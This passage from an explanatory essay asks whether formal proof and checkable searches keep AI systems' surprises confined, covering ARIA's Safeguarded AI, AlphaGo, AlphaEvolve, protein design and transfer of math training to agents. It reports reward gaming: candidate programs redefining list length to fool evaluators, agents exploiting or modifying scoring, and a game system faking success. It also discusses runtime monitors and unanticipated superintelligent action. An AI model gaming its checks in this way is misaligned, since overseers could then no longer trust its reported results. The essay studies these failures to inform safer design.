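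Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems, with guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced a change of plan, because general AI models had improved so quickly that specialized ones no longer seemed worth building. The programme moved £18 million from training models to developing tools for formal modelling and proof.

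Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's applications start with cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027. Its team still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices, but for now the work is much closer to SymCrypt than to a gatekeeper for all powerful AI.

### Whether the world matches the model

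The main objection to these proposals is that a kernel can check the proof but not the world model. If the model is wrong, the theorem may be true while the system causes harm. Even a model of computer hardware can be wrong, although people design and describe hardware precisely. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor while relying on it for their work.

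A model of the human body or of an economy would be far less accurate. To prove that a DNA sequence is safe, someone would need to describe what the resulting molecule does in people and define "harm". A definition based on a list of known viruses would miss new ones, and one that included every possible side effect could rule out most medicines. A capable AI system that searched for a plan with a safety proof might make these problems worse, because errors in the model could make a dangerous plan easy to prove safe. The same kind of search produced the short proof of the false twin prime statement.

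Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people don't have to start with such hard requirements. They argue that many valuable goals have clear specifications, and that it is "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They want people to keep control of the specifications and AI systems to help check that nothing is missing.

Philipp's experience suggests that even this is harder than it sounds. His agent wrote a version of SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer, and swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. The verifier accepted everything because no specification covered the order of the inputs. He found the mistake only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an existing version of SSH.

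Ammann replies with measures that depend less on getting everything right in advance. Her programme aims to build tools to help people find hidden assumptions and odd cases in specifications. While a system runs, a monitor would compare observations with the world model, and a backup controller could take over. The specification could also set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, so nobody would have to prove that harm is impossible.

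This seems a good answer for a power grid, where engineers can measure the frequency continuously and know how to switch to a safer mode. It is much weaker for a new virus, because the first observation that contradicts the model might be an outbreak. Limiting the probability of harm doesn't solve this, because the probability comes from the same world model. Ammann also accepts that the programme's benefits depend partly on how aligned and reliable AI systems are, even though nobody would have to trust them blindly.

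Formal proof probably has most of its practical value in verified software, particularly in cryptography, operating systems and access control, where people can state much of what they want and a mistake can affect millions of users. The stronger claim, that proofs could make powerful AI safe in general, depends on world models and definitions of harm that do not exist yet, and making proofs easier to produce won't provide them.

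### When a verified program runs

Inside Lean it makes no difference how someone proved a theorem, but two programs that meet the same specification can still behave differently in any respect the specification leaves out. The xv6 theorem, for instance, does not cover whether one program can obtain another program's data.

Suppose someone asks an AI system for the fastest program that compares a typed password with the correct one, along with a proof that it always gives the right answer. The program could stop at the first wrong letter, which is faster than checking every letter and still always gives the right answer. But an attacker who can measure the response time precisely enough can tell where the program stopped, and so can guess the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

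Philipp points out that no proof about a program's results can detect such a leak, so he tests for it separately. Until someone runs the password program, the shortcut is a novel answer that anyone can read in the code. Once the program is run, the shortcut becomes a way into people's accounts, even if the AI system that wrote it only output text.

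## Whether other fields keep surprise inside the answer

A verified program doesn't affect the world until somebody runs it. In most other fields, an AI system's work affects the world sooner, sometimes before the system has produced an answer. The table applies the four conditions for confinement (a fixed question, a closed search, inert output and a sound mechanical check) to seven fields, ordered roughly by how well they contain surprises.

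| Field | What fixes the question | What the search touches | Output | What checks it | First condition to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Simulated games | A move | The rules, at the end of the game | None |
| Algorithm search | A scoring program | Programs that the scorer runs | A program, or an object it finds | The scoring program | Inert output |
| Protein structure prediction | A sequence whose folded shape people want to know | A computation | Positions of atoms | A laboratory measurement | Sound mechanical check |
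| Protein design | A shape, a target molecule or a medical effect | A computation | A sequence | Prediction programs, then a laboratory | Sound mechanical check (for a medicine, the fixed question) |
| Engineering design in simulation | Required performance | A simulator | A design | The simulator | Sound mechanical check |
| Experimental science | A measurable aim | Materials and instruments | Results and an explanation | Repeated experiments and expert judgement | Closed search |
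| Advice to people | A person's request | The conversation, and often the web | Text that someone may act on | The person's approval and later events | Fixed question |

### Board games

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its most famous surprise was move 37 of the second game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul with the AlphaGo team, about the move. It was a "shoulder hit", which players learn to use only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake.

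Google DeepMind gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance. According to Google Arts & Culture, this was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a player was to choose it, so it measures how strange the move was by human standards. (Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win, had the same odds.)

AlphaGo could surprise people only through its moves. It searched through possible continuations of the game and output a point on a 19-by-19 grid, and the rules determined who had won. A win doesn't prove that every move was good, so winning is a weaker test of an idea than Lean's check. But players have since found the ideas useful. Silver says a later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study.

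Other games do less to confine surprise to the answer. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of AI systems surprising their developers, including one in which a system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. A collection like this can't show how often such surprises happen, because people remember and submit the striking cases.

### Algorithms that a program can score

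AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for computer programs. People supply a first attempt and an *evaluator*, a program that runs each candidate and scores it. A language model then writes changed copies of the better candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the model changes the best ones again.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The candidates were usually search programs, each given a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One call to the slow language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of objects. On one problem, a small model beat the best published bound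 for a few dollars.

An arrangement of balls is a good example of such an object. The *kissing problem* is to find how many equal balls can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for coins on a table and 12 for balls in ordinary space, but nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions. The record there was 592 until AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Checking it means computing 593 distances from the centre and 175,528 distances between pairs, which is very little work for a computer.

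An evaluator can also lead to a proof. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Gemini Deep Think proved that it works, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean.

A candidate is a program that the evaluator has to run, so it can change how it is scored. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, quotes a user whose candidate "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". A score that depends on the length of a list then no longer measures what its author intended. A separate AI critic reviewed each set-up and caught many loopholes before the search began, but new ones still commonly appeared during it.

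A simpler failure occurred in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). A language model stores data about the text it has already processed, and the researchers wanted a rule for what to keep when memory is short. Two of their four early runs scored 95.6, the same as keeping everything. The programs had omitted the step that cuts the selection to the permitted size, and the evaluator did not check the size. The researchers added that check, repaired both programs and retested them.

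That second case is a gap in the specification, like a sorting program that passes because nobody required it to keep the numbers. Redefining length is closer to novel means, because the candidate changes something the evaluator relies on. When people want an object, such as the 593 points, they can guard against this by saving it as plain numbers and checking it with a separate program, much as Lean users export a finished proof. This doesn't work when they want the program itself, for example because it is fast, since they have to run it to measure its speed.

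AlphaEvolve's language model only proposes changes within a loop that people designed. Some of its successors have more freedom. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent runs the whole search and a verifier scores the results. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents Vesper, which uses coding agents to write the candidates, and warns that the risk of agents exploiting the scoring is particularly acute when they can inspect and modify the evaluator. A single inflated score can also ruin the rest of the search, because later candidates descend from the winner. Vesper therefore has a second agent read each candidate that passes and exclude any that seems to exploit the scoring. This is a sensible precaution, but the second agent's opinion is not a sound check. Unless people isolate agents like these, the search may stop being closed before its output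 stops being inert.

### Proteins and simulated designs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. Predicting that shape takes only computation, and the resulting list of atomic positions does nothing by itself, just like a list of 593 points. In *No Fixed Frame Is Enough*, Spivack groups AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, with AlphaGo because both work in a field with a "cheap, automatic, unambiguous oracle". For proteins, he means the typical distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms.

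This comparison slightly overstates how easily a predicted protein structure can be checked. The distance between the predicted and true positions is easy to calculate only after a laboratory has measured the true ones. Researchers can train and grade a predictor on proteins with known structures, but a prediction is most useful for a protein that nobody has measured, where this test is unavailable. People then have to rely on the predictor's own estimate of its accuracy, which may be good but is not a sound check.

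Protein design reverses the problem. People choose a shape, or a molecule the protein should attach to, and the system proposes a sequence of amino acids. A prediction program can filter out many bad proposals but can miss some, so a laboratory still has to make and test the protein. If the goal is a medicine, the question is also open-ended, because nobody can list everything the protein must not do in a patient.

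Engineering design has a similar weakness. A program can try thousands of fan shapes in a simulator without affecting anything outside the computer, and a drawing of a fan does nothing by itself. But every simulator leaves out some physics, and the search may find a fan that performs well in the simulator only because of the omission. The surprise then comes when somebody builds the fan. One could also blame the question, because people asked for a fan that works well in simulation when they wanted one that works well in reality.

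Testing on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors but lets the search use physical effects that a simulator may leave out. *rich domain*, a short entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Alignment Forum, mentions an old experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to make a clock circuit out of transistors. It made a radio that picked up a clock signal from outside the chip. A search in a simulator without radio waves would never have produced this circuit. The algorithm had no knowledge of radio and no plan, and only kept the circuits that worked.

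### Experiments and advice

In science it matters whether the AI system carries out experiments or only suggests them. Dharna and colleagues report that search algorithms proposed quantum optics experiments that people initially dismissed as impossible but later validated. These novel answers were plans, which people could study before deciding whether to build the experiments.

A system that runs its own laboratory has to mix, heat and measure materials to test its ideas, so each unforeseen step in its search is also an unforeseen physical event. Mixing the wrong chemicals can start a fire, whereas a bad tactic in Lean produces an error message. Operators can restrict which materials the system uses and in what amounts, but they can't completely isolate the search from the physical world, because the system searches by running experiments.

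Advice fails the first condition because a program can't check it. If someone asks an AI system whether to leave a job, a good answer depends partly on what that person will want in five years. The text is inert in the narrow sense that opening it does nothing, but it is useful only if it affects what the reader does. The quickest check is the reader's approval, which flattery can win. Later events are a better guide, but they don't show how the other choice would have turned out.

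### Rich domains

Yudkowsky's entry defines a term for fields in which people can't list the possible strategies in advance. A domain is *rich*, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that:

- its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search through all the best ones
- what people know about how it works doesn't let them easily rule out some event, or show that some goal is out of reach.

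He orders examples from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, to the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe in the real world comes after logical Go because a real-world player also has options that require no skill at the game. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* notes that a chess player could annoy the opponent, offer a bribe, switch the pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

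*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a strong chess program that is unpredictable to a novice opponent only within the game. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

Mathematics satisfies the first half of the definition even more clearly than Go does. A Go board has a finite number of positions, but proofs can be of any length. There isn't even a general way to calculate a maximum length for the shortest proof of a given statement. If there were, a program could determine whether any given statement was provable by checking every text up to that length. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can determine this for a system as strong as Lean's.

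Whether mathematics satisfies the second half depends on which event we want to rule out. In 2025 nobody could rule out a proof that a smooth force can make a fluid blow up, so the domain is very rich for goals inside mathematics. But a prover that can only choose among tactics with no network access can't make the search send an e-mail, however ingenious its proof. In the strictest design from Yudkowsky's dialogue, a verifier outputs 0 or 1 and then destroys the proof, so there are only two possible outputs even though there are infinitely many possible proofs.

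The difficulty of a search is therefore a poor measure of how unpredictable a system's actions are. An assistant with access to someone's e-mail can forward a private message to the wrong person without solving any hard problem. Hard problems make shortcuts more valuable, but a system can take only the shortcuts its interface allows.

Yudkowsky would object that every computer is part of the real world, so even a tic-tac-toe program might in principle turn its transistors into a radio. The clock circuit makes this somewhat plausible. However, the experimenters selected circuits by their physical behaviour, so a stray radio signal could improve the result, whereas it does nothing to make a proof valid. If a physical fault on one machine caused Lean to accept an invalid proof, a second machine would probably reject it. Arbital also mentions that a pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational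 effect on the Moon that nobody could use. A prover likewise could use only effects that it can control, and ordinary tactics give it very few.

This reply is weaker for a superintelligent system, which is what Yudkowsky has in mind. Arbital's working assumption is that any superintelligence with more complicated options than his theorem-proving oracle has at least a one-in-three chance of being able to do things people can't anticipate. The figure is meant to make "almost all" precise and does not come from data. But the distinction is useful, and the agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result already had more complicated options than the oracle, because they could write and run programs.

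### Whether mathematical skill carries over

The skill might carry over from mathematics to other fields even if the confinement doesn't. Developers like to train language models on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and many hope the training will also make the models better at other things.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models with strong results in mathematics and found that most did not carry their gains over to other subjects. The training method seemed to matter most. To test this, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematical problems in two ways. One version learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward only for correct final answers.

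| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

The model improved greatly at mathematics whether it was trained by imitation or by reinforcement. Imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement made it better at programming and left it about as good at following instructions as before. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement changed the model's internal activity much less than imitation did, which may explain why the model kept more of its other abilities.

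Reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve or harm a model's other skills. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), it raised one model's average on puzzles from 9.07% to 24.08%, but another model's programming score fell from 67.46% to 29.59%. *h1* (2025) had more success training a model on chains of school-level problems, which also improved its performance on non-mathematical puzzles and tasks involving long documents.

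Models may carry a way of solving problems from one subject to another. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., 2026) compared training examples that shared a topic with the test problems and examples that shared a method. Sharing a method helped more in all 40 comparisons, which covered five models and several pairs of topics and methods. For example, if a probability problem is solved by counting the same thing in two ways, a combinatorics example that uses this method would help more than a probability example that uses a different one. The comparisons were all within mathematics, but they make transfer to other subjects more plausible, because methods such as looking for what stays constant are useful there too.

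### From solving problems to acting

Transfer to agents is the important case for confinement. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models to use a Python interpreter on mathematical problems alone. On WebInstruct, which has questions from subjects including physics, business and biology, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.4%. Giving it the interpreter without training lowered this to 52.3%, while the version trained on mathematics reached 73.6%. The gain on GPQA was much smaller, from 32.4% to 35.6%. The model had learned when a calculation would help, which was useful in other subjects too.

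Running a calculation is still a very limited kind of action. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on longer tasks before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores in a text-based world, its success rate rose from 1.3% to 11.6%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, its score for partial progress rose from 8.3 to 21.8, but it still completed fewer than 1% of the tasks.

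Some gains in experiments like this one may come from learning the expected form of an answer. Before training, the same model scored 7% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. After training, it scored 35%, and surely not all of that gain was new scientific reasoning. Adding three games to the training, with a reward for each good move, further improved the agent results, to 16.1% in ALFWorld and 42.0 in WebShop.

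Mathematical training can also make a model a worse agent. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports that many models trained for reasoning had lost the ability to call tools in web searches. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that models accustomed to long internal reasoning avoided tools on reasoning problems. Thinking for longer is mostly what helps a model solve an olympiad problem, but an agent fixing a program has to stop and look at the files.

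Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *M2A*, found a way around this conflict. They started with two models built on the same original model, one trained as a coding agent and the other for reasoning. Subtracting the original model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the reasoning model's weights gives *ΔW*, the change due to reasoning training. The simplest way to merge the models is to add some of *ΔW* to the agent's weights, but this also disrupts how the agent switches between thought and action.

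To protect that habit, Wang and colleagues recorded the agent's internal activity just before and after each switch. If the columns of a matrix *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span those patterns of activity, the merged weights are

*W*ₘₑᵣ𝓰ₑ𝒹 = *W*ₐ𝓰ₑₙₜ + *α* · *ΔW* · (*I* − *QQ*ᵀ),

where *α* sets how much reasoning to add. For any recorded pattern *h*, the product (*I* − *QQ*ᵀ)*h* is zero, so the addition has no effect on it. Wang and colleagues tested the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects:

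| Model | Problems solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 44.0% | 175 |
| Reasoning model alone | 0.2% | 9 |
| One model trained on both kinds of data | 41.1% | 150 |
| Simple merge | 47.6% | 87 |
| Merge that protects the agent's habits | 51.2% | 178 |

The protected merge also changed how the agent worked. It searched more before its first edit and made fewer edits overall.

The reasoning model was close to useless as an agent, but arithmetic on its weights moved some of its skill into a model that could act. A very low score as an agent is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks skills an agent could use. The reasoning model's training covered more than mathematics, so the experiment doesn't isolate mathematical skill. The models were also small, and the largest systems may behave differently.

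Still, the results suggest that a model is confined by its interface rather than by what it has learned. AlphaProof is a partial exception, because its network has only produced tactics and would need a lot more training to do anything else. A general language model that proves theorems in Lean may later get access to a company's files, and its good behaviour in Lean would be poor evidence of what it will do with them.

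### Turning problems into checkable questions

If confinement depends on the interface, people could try to bring more of their problems to interfaces like Lean's. The case for this is better than the table suggests, because many scientific problems are hard to solve but easy to evaluate, as *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) points out. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's method to one such problem, filling a grid with 0s and 1s so that it has as many 1s as possible while avoiding certain patterns.

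Practical problems can have this form too. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) is about speeding up code that computes with encrypted data without decrypting it. People want this code to be correct and fast, and an evaluator can test both. Some other software can be checked against a formal specification of what people want. People can often write an evaluator in hours and then reuse it for as many searches as they like.

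A problem doesn't have to be fully checkable for AI to help. A laboratory that can test ten proteins a week benefits greatly from a program that narrows a million candidates to ten. Dharna and colleagues recommend this approach for science, with AI systems proposing surprising but testable ideas for people to filter.

The opposing case is that, for the most valuable problems, success depends on what happens in the world. Walczak, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, points out that AlphaGo could simulate whether move 37 would work, while nobody can simulate whether an audience will laugh or whether a research direction will prove useful in twenty years. More computing power alone would not fix this, because an audience reacts to the new thing itself, so records of how people reacted to older things are an unreliable test. The same goes for a new law or school curriculum. Optimizing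 a curriculum for exam results, for example, could improve those results without necessarily giving students a better education.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives this view some support. It compared training language models with a mechanical verifier and with a *reward model*, a second network that estimates how highly people would rate an answer. Training with the reward model on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training with the verifier on mathematics did. But training with the verifier soon stopped helping on open-ended tasks, whatever requests the researchers used. Improving at those tasks took a reward closer to human judgement, which is easier to fool than a verifier.

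The optimists seem to be right about parts of problems, and solving those parts can be worth a lot. For whole problems, what a check measures usually differs from what people want, and a long search makes that difference matter more. After a million candidates have been ranked by one score, the winner's remaining faults are mostly ones the score doesn't measure. So a design chosen this way needs more careful real-world testing than an engineer's first sketch, even if it scores far better.
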